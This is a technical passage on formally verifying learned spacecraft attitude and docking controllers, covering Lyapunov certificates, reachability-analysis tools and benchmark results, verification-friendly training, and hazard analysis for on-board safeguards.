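1. V is zero at the target.
2. V is positive everywhere else.
3. V(x⁺) < V(x) everywhere except at the target.

A function that meets them is a certificate of asymptotic stability.

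Checking programs usually work on a box of states, such as all attitude errors up to 20 degrees and all rates up to 5 degrees per second. A craft that starts near the edge of the box and moves outwards can leave it while V is still falling, so the box is not a region of attraction. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, therefore claim as the region of attraction only the states in the box where V is below its lowest value on the edge. In discrete time the state can also jump over the edge, so Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, also compute the lowest V in the band outside the box that a single step can reach.

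Condition 3 fails near the target if the policy commands a nonzero torque at the target, and nothing in SAC prevents this. Dai and colleagues subtract the network's output at the target from every command. Wu and colleagues instead exclude a small cube around the target from the check and require V to fall by at least a fixed amount ζ per step outside it, so a craft that starts at x₀ reaches the cube within V(x₀)/ζ steps. The craft may leave the cube again, but it stays in a somewhat larger set around the target.

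### Why the critic does not qualify

The critic looks like a ready-made candidate, since a craft near its target usually has few penalties ahead of it. Write c(x) for the penalty at the current step and V(x) for the discounted total of all penalties under a fixed policy without randomness. Then

V(x) = c(x) + γV(x⁺)

Solving for V(x⁺) and subtracting V(x) gives the change over one step:

V(x⁺) − V(x) = −[c(x) − (1 − γ)V(x)] / γ

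So V falls only where c(x) is greater than (1 − γ)V(x). Without discounting, γ is 1 and V falls wherever there is any penalty. With discounting, (1 − γ)V is a weighted average of the present and all future penalties, so V falls only if the present penalty is above that average.

V is constant for a craft that has lost its target and is penalised 10 points at every step. In the earlier example of an unstable loop with a finite value, the error grows by 0.4 per cent per step and γ is 0.99. The discounted average of the penalties is then 4.8 times the present penalty, so V rises. V does not fall in either case, so we could detect the failure from an exact V. But V can also rise in a loop that works. Suppose the reward penalises only pointing error, and the craft passes through the target attitude while still turning. The penalty is zero at that moment but not afterwards, so V rises however well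 the policy then brings the craft back.

The discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is the policy's horizon in steps. In these terms, V falls only where it is smaller than the present penalty times the horizon. Multiplying by the length of a step gives the horizon in seconds:

| Training | γ | Step, seconds | Horizon, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delft, converged SAC run | 0.99 | 0.02 | 2 |
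| Delft, failing SAC runs | 0.999 | 0.02 | 20 |
| Delft, ADHDP | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| InnoCube (LeLaR), PPO variant | 0.95 | 1 | 20 |
| Retagne, SAC | 0.99 | 10 | 1,000 |

A policy can be stable even when its discount horizon is shorter than the manoeuvre. InnoCube's policy took 44 to 124 seconds to settle in its December manoeuvres. Discounting reduces the weight of a reward to 10 per cent of its initial value after 44 seconds and to 0.2 per cent after 124 seconds.

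### When the best discounted policy is stable

Discounting can make even a perfectly trained policy unstable. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, discuss an example from Postoyan and colleagues (2017) in which the state doubles at every step unless the controller acts:

x⁺ = 2x + u, with penalty x² + u²

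The optimal policy stabilises this system only if γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.2, the optimal policy is about u = −0.62x, and the state still grows by 38 per cent per step. Stopping the growth would add a larger penalty than the discounted penalties it avoids.

Postoyan and colleagues also give a general test, which adds a quadratic term to V and looks for a γ above which the sum must fall. In this example, the test guarantees stability only for γ above 0.809. The true threshold is far lower, so a loop can fail the test and still be stable.

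A spacecraft is an easier case, because it doesn't accelerate away from rest when the controller applies no torque. For small errors about one axis and short control steps, the exact solution of the discounted problem stabilises the spacecraft for any positive γ, as long as the reward penalises both pointing error and torque. With the reward, discount and step length of the converged Delft run, the optimal law would shrink errors about the axis of greatest inertia with a time constant of about 1.2 seconds, compared with 0.95 seconds without discounting. The failing runs used a higher γ, so discounting is not a good explanation for their drift.

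SAC doesn't compute this optimum, though, and its critic differs from V in two further ways. The entropy bonus changes the equation to

V(x) = E[c(x, a) + α log π(a|x)] + γE[V(x⁺)]

where E averages over the policy's random torques. V is now generally not zero at the target, and its lowest point may lie elsewhere if the policy is more random there. With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.01, a lasting difference of 0.1 in entropy changes V by 0.1. Under the Delft reward, a 1-degree error that lasts forever changes it by only 0.076.

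The other difference is the critic's error. If its estimates are off by up to e, the estimated V is certain to fall only where c − (1 − γ)V is greater than 2γe. Under the Delft reward, the penalty at 1 degree is 0.00076, so e would have to be below 0.0004. This limit shrinks closer to the target, so any fixed error eventually exceeds it.

### Searching for counterexamples

The PD law's energy function cannot be used to prove a network stable. Its rate of change is ω·(cε + τ). For this to be zero or negative for every slow rotation, the torque at rest must be exactly −cε. A trained network will not match that formula, so the Lyapunov function V has to be chosen to fit the policy.

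The usual method trains V on sampled states with a loss that adds up the violations, for example the average of

max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V(x⁺) − V(x))

*Learning-Based Stable Optimal Guidance for Spacecraft Close-Proximity Operations* (2025) uses a loss of this kind, known as the Lyapunov risk, for spacecraft guidance. A loss of zero shows only that the sampled states satisfy the Lyapunov conditions, so a checking program searches the whole region for a state that violates them. Any state it finds joins the training data, and the network trains again. The loop ends when the checker proves that no such state exists in the region.

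Dai and colleagues turn the check into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their networks use piecewise-linear units, of which the simplest is the ReLU, whose output w is its input y if y is positive and zero otherwise. If y lies between a negative bound L and a positive bound U, the following constraints describe the unit exactly:

w ≥ 0, w ≥ y, w ≤ Ub, w ≤ y − L(1 − b), with b = 0 or 1

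The solver searches for the state at which V rises most. If V doesn't rise even there, the proof is complete. Each unit adds a variable b, and in the worst case each added variable doubles the run time.

Bound propagation is faster. The program α,β-CROWN computes upper and lower bounds on every operation over a box of states and combines them into a bound on V(x⁺) − V(x). If the upper bound is negative, the whole box passes; otherwise, the program splits the box and tries again. The bounds are loose because they don't fully account for how quantities depend on each other. For example, crude bounds on x − x, for x between −1 and 1, would allow anything from −2 to 2. α,β-CROWN keeps some of this dependence, but its bounds are still loose because the expression contains the policy, the dynamics and two copies of V.

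The newest exact method divides the region along the boundaries where ReLU units switch. V is linear inside each piece, so its lowest value there is at a corner, and only the spacecraft's dynamics and the policy remain nonlinear. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to certify a fixed neural controller for a two-link robot arm with four state variables. Checking the final V took 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and another leading checker failed to finish within an hour. The whole process, including training V, took 53 minutes.

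Yarbrough and colleagues also certified a model with ten state variables in 77 seconds, but it is an epidemic model with no controller. They prove that checking a ReLU network of this kind is co-NP-complete, so all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. Their comparison of certified boxes with other methods' regions of attraction favors Hyperlyve, because paths can leave a box.

Checking stability is now a standard benchmark for programs that verify neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a controller for a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network to keep the task manageable.

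### Training the policy and the certificate together

A policy trained only for reward may be stable even if no small network can represent a Lyapunov function for it. Many teams therefore train the policy and the Lyapunov function together, updating both with counterexamples, which are states where the Lyapunov conditions fail. This produces a new policy, so it doesn't certify one already trained with soft actor-critic (SAC).

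| Study | System | State variables | Region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | Box: all angles, up to 5 rad/s | Under 3 hours |
| Dai and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | Large box, angles up to 90 degrees | 1 day |
| Dai and colleagues | Full quadrotor | 12 | Small box | 65.7 hours |
| Wu and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | Volume 61 | 8 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues | Cart with a pole | 4 | Volume 0.021 | Up to 1.6 hours |
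| Wu and colleagues | Planar take-off drone | 6 | Volume 0.011 | 13 hours |

Volume exaggerates how small the certified regions are for the last two systems. Wu and colleagues checked each of the drone's six state variables from −1 to 1, and the certified region fills less than 0.02 per cent of that box. But a cube with the same volume would reach about 0.24 in each direction, which is 14 degrees for an angle in radians. A more serious limitation is that the check leaves out everything within 0.1 of the target. The proof therefore shows only that the drone gets from roughly 0.24 to roughly 0.1, which is far from pointing accuracy.

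A policy can still work outside a small certified region. Dai and colleagues simulated the planar quadrotor from 10,000 random starts, many outside the box they had checked. The neural controller succeeded in 9,996 cases. A linear quadratic regulator, a classical optimal controller designed without regard to the thrust limits, succeeded in 8,078. The simulations are evidence of good performance, but the proof covers only the smaller certified region.

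A proof also holds only for the model it uses. Dai and colleagues replaced the equations of motion with a neural network, but a sufficiently accurate network for the full quadrotor would have been too large for the solver. When they simulated the certified controller with the original equations, V sometimes rose. The quadrotor still reached its target in every simulation, although the proof did not guarantee this under the original equations.

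One remedy is to require V to fall by a margin at every step. If V changes by at most K per unit change of state, and the model predicts the next state to within δ, the margin must exceed Kδ. Close to the target, V falls by less than any fixed margin, so a constant model error again leaves a small region around the target without a proof. Wu and colleagues avoid the network model by enclosing the true equations between linear bounds, which they tighten wherever the checker finds a false counterexample. For a spacecraft, the bounds would also have to enclose the uncertainty in its inertia.

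Full checks are slow, so most of the progress has come from running fewer of them. Wu and colleagues search for counterexamples by following the gradient of the violation, and call the exact solver only when this search finds nothing. Without the gradient search, training the pendulum controller took over 300 seconds instead of 8. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) leaves the full check until training has finished. It also stops penalising violations outside the region to be certified, which makes training easier and the certified regions larger. Its controllers for a pendulum and a planar quadrotor work from partial measurements, with a second network that estimates the rest of the state. This estimation matters for satellites because errors in the estimated state can cause drift.

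*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) penalises loose bounds during training. Two of the paper's policies steered a simulated vehicle almost identically, but the one trained with the larger penalty had much tighter bounds. How hard a policy is to verify therefore depends partly on how it was trained, not only on how it behaves.

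### Correcting the value function

Long and colleagues start from a policy that is already trained, which suits an engineer who has a SAC controller and wants to know whether it is stable. They keep the learned value function J, add a correction network φ, and force the sum to be zero at the target and positive elsewhere:

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + β|x|²

Here 0 stands for the target and β is a small positive number. They also relax condition 3. V may rise for a few steps as long as a weighted average over the next M steps is lower than V now:

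(1/M) Σ σᵢ V(xᵢ) < V(x), for i from 1 to M

The weights σᵢ are non-negative and average at least 1, so the inequality can hold only if V is lower than now in at least one of the M steps. Repeating the argument from that step shows that V eventually falls to zero. If the policy's output has no jumps, V can't rise far between those steps. In the doubling example, allowing two steps instead of one lowers the guaranteed threshold for γ from 0.809 to 0.623, and longer windows bring it closer to the true value of 1/3.

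The method can handle policies that must first move away from the target. A pendulum with a weak motor, for example, must swing back and forth before it can stand upright. Long and colleagues trained a V for a SAC policy on this task with M = 15, and another for a SAC policy that swings up a pole on a cart with M = 20. The condition held at all 10,000 test states for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart.

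These tests are not proofs, because even if a million random states pass, up to about 3 states in a million could still violate the condition (with 95 per cent confidence), and the system could get stuck there. Long and colleagues also left out a small ball around the target, because trained policies often settle near the target but not exactly on it.

Training the policy and certificate together, with fixed weights and α,β-CROWN as the checker, produced formal proofs. For the pendulum, going from one step to three more than doubled the volume of the certified region, from 42.9 to 89.6. For a path-following vehicle and a planar quadrotor with six state variables, the gain was only about 10 per cent. Verification took longer because the checker has to bound several future states.

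The window would have to be long enough for a spacecraft to make progress. Fifteen steps cover 15 seconds on InnoCube but only 0.3 seconds in the Delft simulator, which may be too short for a craft turning the wrong way to reverse.

### A docking spacecraft

The most complete proof for a learned spacecraft controller concerns position, not attitude. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) simulated a 12 kg spacecraft approaching another in two dimensions, with thrusters that produce up to 1 newton along each axis. The state consists of two position variables and two velocity variables. The spacecraft must reach a square with 0.7-metre sides around the other spacecraft while staying within a speed limit that decreases as it gets closer.

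The researchers first trained networks of different sizes with PPO and simulated each from 4,000 random starts. Nearly all the networks docked reliably, but many broke the speed limit. One with two layers of 32 units docked every time but stayed within the limit in only 5 per cent of runs. Docking took 50 steps or more on average, too many for a checker to follow step by step, so the researchers used a certificate instead.

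A Lyapunov barrier certificate proves both arrival and safety. With two thresholds β < α, the function has to meet these conditions:

- V is at most β at every permitted start.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state.
- Wherever V is at most β and the craft has not yet arrived, V falls by at least ε per step.

If the certificate's value for a craft starts below β, it can never reach α. The value also can't keep decreasing forever, so the craft must eventually reach its target. Mandal and colleagues trained a policy with two layers of 20 units together with a certificate with two layers of 30, then checked both with the program Marabou. They made five attempts per region and allowed 12 hours for each.

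The ordinary method produced one verified certificate in 25 attempts, for starts within 1 metre of the target along each axis. Fixing the certificate's values in advance inside the goal and the unsafe region left less to learn and extended the verified range to 3 metres. Building certificates in stages extended it further. Each new policy only has to bring the craft into the region that the previous certificate covers, where the previous policy takes over. Five stages covered starts up to 11 metres away and took about 5.7 hours.

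The stages are promising for attitude control, where one policy could slow and turn the craft and another could hold it on target. But the docking result depends on Marabou treating the orbital equations exactly, which it can do because they are linear in this model. The equations of rotation are nonlinear because they contain products of the state variables. The guarantee also puts only a loose limit on docking time. Mandal and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁷, so V could take up to ten million steps to fall by 1, although in simulation the craft docks in about 50. The certificate covers the craft only until it arrives, while a satellite has to hold its attitude afterwards.

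### SAC with a Lyapunov constraint

Instead of certifying a finished policy, a designer can add the Lyapunov condition to SAC's training. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *LC-SAC*, first fly a conventional controller and fit a linear model to the data, using extra nonlinear functions of the state as additional coordinates z:

z⁺ = Az + Bu

For a linear model, classical optimal control gives a matrix P and a candidate Lyapunov function V = zᵀPz without further learning. SAC then trains its critics as usual, but the policy's loss includes a penalty wherever the model predicts that V will rise. The penalty averages the violations in the worst quarter of each batch, and its weight increases while violations exceed a small tolerance.

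Kushwaha and Biron tested the method on a cart with a pole and on two quadrotor models with up to 12 state variables, using five seeds per task. On the cart, ordinary SAC earned 106 points on average, with a standard deviation of 52 because one seed failed almost completely. A variant of the method that penalises the average violation earned 132 with a standard deviation of 1. The main version earned 110 and also had one failed seed. On the planar quadrotor, the main version's reward was 8 to 9 per cent below that of ordinary SAC and varied about as much. The evidence for the paper's claim of a dramatic reduction in variance therefore comes mainly from the cart. Adding V to the reward instead of the policy's loss was much worse, and cut the reward on the full quadrotor by more than 90 per cent.

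None of this proves stability. Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge that their analysis covers the fitted linear model, not the real system. For the cart and the full quadrotor, they also had to shrink the matrix A, because some errors in the fitted models grew by up to 31 per cent per step without control and the calculation of P failed. The resulting V therefore applies to a more stable system than the one they measured. They require only that V not rise, which by itself keeps the state near the target but doesn't bring it there. Even in the model, some violations of this condition remained at the end of training.

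*Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds to SAC a Lyapunov function learned from the replay buffer. Along simulated paths, this function violated the decrease condition less often than those of two earlier methods. The result helps in choosing between training methods, but like any test on samples, it can't rule out violations at states that weren't tested.

### Certificates for attitude

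Attitude coordinates can break down in a way that the coordinates of fixed-axis pendulums and docking spacecraft don't. *Learning-Based Stable Optimal Control for Infinite-Time Nonlinear Regulation Problems* (2025) includes a rigid body with six state variables, three of them Euler angles, which describe an attitude as three successive rotations. The equations divide by the cosine of the second angle and break down when it reaches 90 degrees, so a certificate in these coordinates can't extend to that angle. With quaternions, V must have the same value at q and −q, or the certificate may hold for a controller that unwinds.

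*Learning Neural Maximal Lyapunov Functions on SO(n)* (2026) avoids both problems by defining the neural Lyapunov function directly on rotation matrices. No continuous control law can stabilise a spacecraft from every starting attitude, so a certificate for a continuous policy must still exclude some states.

The strongest recent attitude certificate, in *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026), is for a hand-tuned PD-type controller that works on rotation matrices and updates its torque every 0.1 seconds. The decrease condition is a polynomial inequality in 12 variables, nine for the rotation matrix and three for the rotation rate. If the craft starts at rest, the certified region includes every attitude up to 126.9 degrees from the target. The simulation method maps rational numbers to rational numbers, so rounding can't push a state off the set of true rotations. A region this large shows that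 the geometry of rotation is manageable, even with a realistic control step. Replacing the PD law with a trained network would make the inequality far more complicated.

Attitude and rotation rate add up to six state variables, as many as the planar quadrotors that checkers can already handle. A policy like InnoCube's, which also receives the wheel speeds and its own previous command, has at least 12, and stacked observations add more. If a checker divided each variable into only ten intervals, it would have a million boxes to check with six variables and a trillion with 12. The inputs that help a policy avoid wheel saturation and cancel steady disturbances therefore make its stability much harder to prove.

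## Computing the set of states a controller can reach

Reachability analysis, which does not need a Lyapunov function, starts from a box of possible initial states and computes a region guaranteed to contain every state the closed loop can be in after one control step, then after two, and so on. If none of these regions touches an unsafe set, this proves that none of the infinitely many starting states in the box leads there within the time covered, whereas a simulation checks only one starting state.

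The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) calls computing the states a controller can reach forward reachability. Backward reachability starts from a set of final states and finds the earlier states that lead to it, so it is suited to finding a region of attraction. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) computes an inner set whose states all reach the target and an outer set that contains every state that can reach it. The method requires networks with special polynomial activations, and its closed-loop example is a linearised model of a simulated running robot, so the guarantee does not extend to the full simulator. The tools researchers have tried on attitude control use forward reachability.

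### One control step at a time

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a box of states, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable.
2. Bound the network's output over the box, which gives a range for each torque.
3. Bound the spacecraft's motion over one control period, for every state in the box and every torque in its range. This includes the states between updates, because the craft could pass through the unsafe set there.
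4. Check whether the region overlaps the unsafe set.
5. Enclose the states at the end of the period in a new box and repeat.

Every bound is an overestimate, so the computed region contains every state the controller can reach, and a proof that this region avoids the unsafe set is reliable. If the computed region overlaps the unsafe set, the true region may still avoid it, so the program can only return "unknown".

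The bounds loosen even in a very simple case. Take a craft with an inertia of 1 kg·m² that turns about one axis, under a PD law with torque −θ − 2ω, updated every 0.1 seconds. To a first approximation,

θ⁺ = θ + 0.1ω

ω⁺ = −0.1θ + 0.8ω

Every motion of this loop dies away, eventually by about 10 per cent per step. Now suppose the program keeps only a box, with half-widths r for the angle and s for the rate. Any angle in the box can occur with any rate, so the minus sign no longer helps and the widths add:

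r⁺ = r + 0.1s

s⁺ = 0.1r + 0.8s

These widths eventually grow by about 4 per cent per step. If r and s start equal, the box is 4.1 times as wide in angle after 30 steps, although the true range of angles has shrunk to a third of its original width. In reality, a craft that is far off target soon starts turning back. The box omits this connection, so it includes craft that are far off target and still turning away.

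Splitting the starting box reduces the overestimate. If the program cuts each side into ten, it follows 100 small boxes. Each still grows 4.1-fold, but from a tenth of the width, and the true motion draws the boxes closer together. After 30 steps, they span 0.7 times the original range of angles. As with Lyapunov checks, the computation required rises quickly with the number of variables.

Another remedy is to use a shape that keeps the connection between angle and rate. A zonotope is the set of all points

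c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …, with each β between −1 and 1

where c is the centre and the vectors g set the shape. A linear step transforms c and the vectors exactly, so a zonotope would give the true width in this example. The network's activations and the products in the rotation equations are not linear, however. Each of them adds an error term, and the errors build up over the steps.

### Four tools and one attitude problem

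ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for programs that verify control systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2026 edition, in which four tools, all run on the same server, attempted 12 problems with neural controllers. CORA uses zonotopes extended with products of the β terms. CROWN-Reach bounds the network between linear functions and encloses the motion in Taylor models, which are polynomials with an added error range. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the motion and zonotopes for the network. immrax tracks intervals or polytopes and assumes that the network updates its command continuously, whereas the problems specify a fixed control period.

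The attitude problem has six state variables: three rotation rates and three Rodrigues parameters, which are the components of n tan(θ/2) for a rotation by angle θ about the unit axis n. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons updates the torque every 0.1 seconds. The possible initial states form a box 0.01 wide in each variable, which is about 0.6 degrees per second in rate and roughly half a degree in attitude. At the centre of the box, the craft is 105 degrees off target and rotating at 55 degrees per second. The craft must avoid a second small box of states for 3 seconds, or 30 control steps.

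The table gives the results for this problem and for the others discussed below, with times in seconds.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Verified, 5.2 | Verified, 3.2 | Contradictory, 0.9 | Verified, 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | Verified, 33.4 | Verified, 3,466 | No result | Unknown, 9.5 |
| Docking | Unknown, 95.0 | No result | No result | Unknown, 7.5 |
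| Navigation, standard network | Verified, 412 | Verified, 135 | No result | Not verified |
| Navigation, robust network | Verified, 2.3 | Verified, 22.5 | Verified, 32.6 | Verified, 7.6 |

The competition's results table lists the attitude problem as falsified for immrax, but the accompanying text reports a proof. The previous year's *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) contains the same contradiction. Either result would apply to a slightly different closed loop, because immrax leaves out the 0.1-second hold. A fifth tool, NNV, could not verify the attitude problem in the 2025 competition.

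The three proofs agree and took only a few seconds each, which is good evidence that the tools can handle rotation in three dimensions. They are much weaker evidence about learned attitude control, partly because the network was trained by supervised learning to imitate a known nonlinear controller, not by reinforcement learning. A network that copies a smooth control law may well be smooth, whereas reinforcement learning can produce the steep, switch-like policies that Mysore and colleagues observed.

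Avoiding a set for 3 seconds is also very different from converging to a target. A craft would pass this benchmark even with its controller switched off. Without torque, 8ω₁² − ω₃² stays constant under the benchmark's equations. Its value is at least 1.11 everywhere in the starting box and at most 0.32 in the unsafe set, so an uncontrolled craft that starts in the box can never reach the unsafe set.

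The computed sets do not suggest convergence either. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) analysed a discrete-time version of the problem with their own tool, CLIPPER. It estimates which split would tighten the final bound most, and it can split the set partway through the run as well as at the start. With 96 pieces, CLIPPER's final set was 40 per cent smaller in volume than the one obtained by splitting only at the start, or about 8 per cent narrower per dimension. Even so, it had the volume of a box 0.08 wide in each variable, eight times the width of the starting box. Proving convergence requires a computed set that shrinks. If a later set fits inside an earlier one, the result holds for unlimited time, as with a Lyapunov function.

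The model's coefficients imply moments of inertia in the ratio 4:2:1, which is impossible for a rigid body because no moment can exceed the sum of the other two. The attitude equations printed in the competition report also differ from those of a real rotation. If a craft is off target about the first axis only and turns about that axis, its error about the other two should stay zero, but in these equations it does not. These errors matter little when comparing tools, but an engineer would have to correct the model before using it for a real craft.

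### From one small box to a useful region

An engineer would want to cover all the states a satellite might start from. Take a cube that runs from −1 to 1 in each of the six variables, which allows attitude errors of 90 degrees about a single axis and rates of 57 degrees per second. Boxes 0.01 wide divide each side into 200, so the cube contains

200⁶ = 6.4 × 10¹³ boxes

At 5.2 seconds per box, CORA would need about ten million years on one machine.

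This naive count assumes that every box must be as small as the competition's and that every state in the cube matters. Most satellites never need to recover from 57 degrees per second. If the rates only have to cover about 3 degrees per second in each direction, ten boxes per rate are enough, and the time falls to about 1,300 years. If the tool could also handle boxes 0.1 wide at the same speed, 8,000 boxes would cover the region in less than 12 hours.

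We don't yet know whether it could, and the quadrotor problem gives mixed evidence. The drone has 12 state variables, and the starting box is 0.8 wide in each of the six that describe position and velocity. CORA verified this box in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to split it into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only with a box a hundred times narrower in each of those six variables. The usable box size therefore depends heavily on the tool and the problem.

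A program can also shorten the computation by adapting the box size to the region, running many boxes in parallel, and stopping work on a box once it lies inside a set that has already passed. But a useful proof must cover far more than 3 seconds, and the additional inputs of a policy like InnoCube's would multiply the number of boxes.

### A docking controller without a proof

The competition's docking problem is closer to a learned spacecraft policy. Its network was trained by reinforcement learning and has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the same size as the SAC networks in the Delft runs. The craft moves in two dimensions, so there are only four state variables, and the equations of motion are linear. For 40 seconds, its speed in metres per second must stay below

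0.2 + 2nd

where d is the distance to the other spacecraft in metres and n is the orbital rate, 0.001027 radians per second.

The approaches CORA simulated looked stable, but the reachable set it computed grew without bound, and it returned "unknown" after 95 seconds. The one-axis example failed in the same way, since the box grew although every motion died away. JuliaReach also failed. Akinwande and colleagues ran a discrete-time version of the problem, and neither CLIPPER nor any of the five tools they compared it with solved it.

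Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting box does leave very little margin. At its nearest corner, 99 metres from the other spacecraft, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the fastest start is at 0.396, so a bound 2 per cent too loose would fail at once. JuliaReach found a proof when its developers halved the range of starting velocities. But the speed limit cannot explain why CORA's set grew, because the set depends only on the network and the motion.

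In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) avoided the hardest part of the calculation, bounding the network's output, by changing the type of network. Their policies divide the state space into cells and give one fixed command in each, so there is no output to bound within a cell. The group used PPO to train three such docking policies and proved all three safe until docking, from a larger starting region than the competition's. Each proof covered more than 850 control steps and took between 15 and 65 minutes.

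Two of the policies needed repairs first. When the computed set reaches an unsafe state, the method finds the latest step at which a different command would still have kept the spacecraft safe, and changes the command only in the affected cells. One policy needed changes in five cells. The other, which had been unsafe in 24 per cent of simulated runs from the starting region, needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total.

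Nobody has verified the competition's own network, although all its simulated runs from the starting region were safe. A policy for a simulated car was also safe in 1,000 runs, but the analysis found a possible collision at the third step. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether this was a real but rare failure or the result of a loose bound. Changing 39 cells was enough to prove the policy safe.

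Cell-based policies are promising for large turns but less suited to fine pointing. The command is constant within a cell, so it does not respond to the craft's motion until the craft crosses into another cell. Cells near the target would have to be smaller than the permitted pointing error, and with six variables that requires many more cells.

### Training a network to be easier to verify

The navigation problem compares two networks on the same task. A robot starts near one corner of a square area and must reach a goal within 6 seconds without touching an obstacle. Both networks have two hidden layers of 64 neurons and were trained with reinforcement learning, but the training of the second, "robust" network also penalised sensitivity to input errors. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard network and 2.3 seconds for the robust one. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the standard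 network and 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach and immrax verified only the robust network.

The training method comes from Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*. At each training step, they replace the measured state by a small set of states around it, with radius ε, and compute a zonotope that contains all the commands the network could give for that set. In the simpler of their two versions, training then maximises

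Q(s, a) − (η/ε) ln(width of the command set)

where a is the command at the centre of the set and η sets the strength of the penalty. The first term rewards good control as usual, and the second favours networks whose commands vary little across the set.

A flatter network helps the proof because the width of the torque range is roughly the network's slope times the width of the box. Each control step then adds less uncertainty, so the next box is smaller, and the reduction compounds over the run. Training also tightens the bounds themselves, since the penalty acts on the computed set and not only on the true range of commands. Chaudhury and colleagues' penalty on loose bounds works in a similar way.

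If the penalty is too strong, training could favor a policy whose torque is stuck at the limit, which is useless as a controller but easy to bound because its command set has almost zero width. In Wendl and colleagues' tests, the robust policies were more cautious, and a simulated drone reached its goal more slowly. However, the researchers could verify policies with input errors up to nine times as large as with standard training. Training against individual worst-case errors, a common alternative, made policies more robust to those errors but did not improve the guaranteed performance.

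The simpler version took 58 to 85 per cent longer to train than normal. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) goes further and penalises the growth of the reachable set over a whole run, which includes the effects of both the motion and the network. Large sets early on can make training unstable, so the method uses a curriculum to stabilise it.

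Wendl and colleagues used DDPG and TD3, not SAC. SAC also trains its policy through the critics, so a designer could add the same penalty to the policy's loss and apply it to the mean command, which is the one used in flight. The entropy bonus should not conflict with the penalty directly, because it rewards random variation at a given state, while the penalty acts on differences between the commands at neighbouring states. An engineer would still have to check that the flatter policy removes small pointing errors, since a low slope near the target also weakens the correction of a steady disturbance.

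## Hazard analysis, on-board limits and fallback controllers

No proof yet covers a learned attitude controller over all the states a satellite might reach, and even a large test campaign misses some failures. A mission that flies such a controller therefore needs on-board safeguards that work whatever torque the controller commands. Engineers begin choosing these safeguards with a hazard analysis, which traces how the satellite could be harmed and what would prevent it.

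### Starting from the failure of a part

Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) starts with individual parts and functions. For each one, engineers list the ways it can fail, trace the effect of each failure on the satellite, and rank the failures by severity and likelihood. The highest-ranked failures need a safeguard.

For InnoCube, Djebko and colleagues identified three critical failures, and all of them leave the satellite spinning too fast:

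- A faulty controller spins up the satellite with the reaction wheels.
- The wheels absorb momentum from disturbances, and then lose power before the magnetorquers have drained it.
- The magnetorquers receive wrong commands for a long time.

Above 20 degrees per second, the rotation can strain the flexible antenna rods, weaken the radio link and make the solar panels less effective. Even a weak magnetorquer, if it always pushed in the direction of rotation, would bring the satellite from rest to 20 degrees per second in about 4 minutes around the long axis, or about 18 minutes around a broad one.

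FMECA is better suited to failures that begin with a broken part than to failures in which a working computer runs the policy correctly and the policy still turns the satellite the wrong way.

### Starting from the accident

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from unacceptable losses and works back to the commands that could cause them. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a hypothetical US Air Force flight test. A neural network, assumed to be trained with PPO, would fly an aircraft into formation behind a piloted one, while separate software would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the test range.

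The analysis lists five kinds of accident, from injury to a failed mission, and six hazards that could lead to them, such as flying too close to another aircraft. The team then drew a diagram of every controller, human or automatic, with the commands it sends and the feedback it receives. For each signal, they asked whether it could cause a hazard if it came in the wrong situation, too early, too late or not at all, or if it lasted too long or not long enough. They wrote a scenario for each dangerous case and derived a safety requirement from it.

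Some of these scenarios can occur while every component is working. For example, the crew may need to change the boundary of the permitted airspace during flight. If the aircraft is already close to the new boundary and flying towards it, it may be unable to turn in time. The team therefore added a check that rejects such a boundary before it reaches the safety software. The analysis also showed that the original design lacked several feedback signals.

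The same four questions can be asked about a satellite's torque commands:

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong situation | Torque speeds up a craft that is already at its rate limit | Block torque that would raise the rate further |
| Missing | A wheel does not respond, so the craft does not brake | Compare the commanded torque with the measured rotation |
| Wrong duration | Full torque continues after braking should have begun | Limit the time at full torque |
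| Wrong time | The policy uses an old attitude reading | Command zero torque when readings are out of date |

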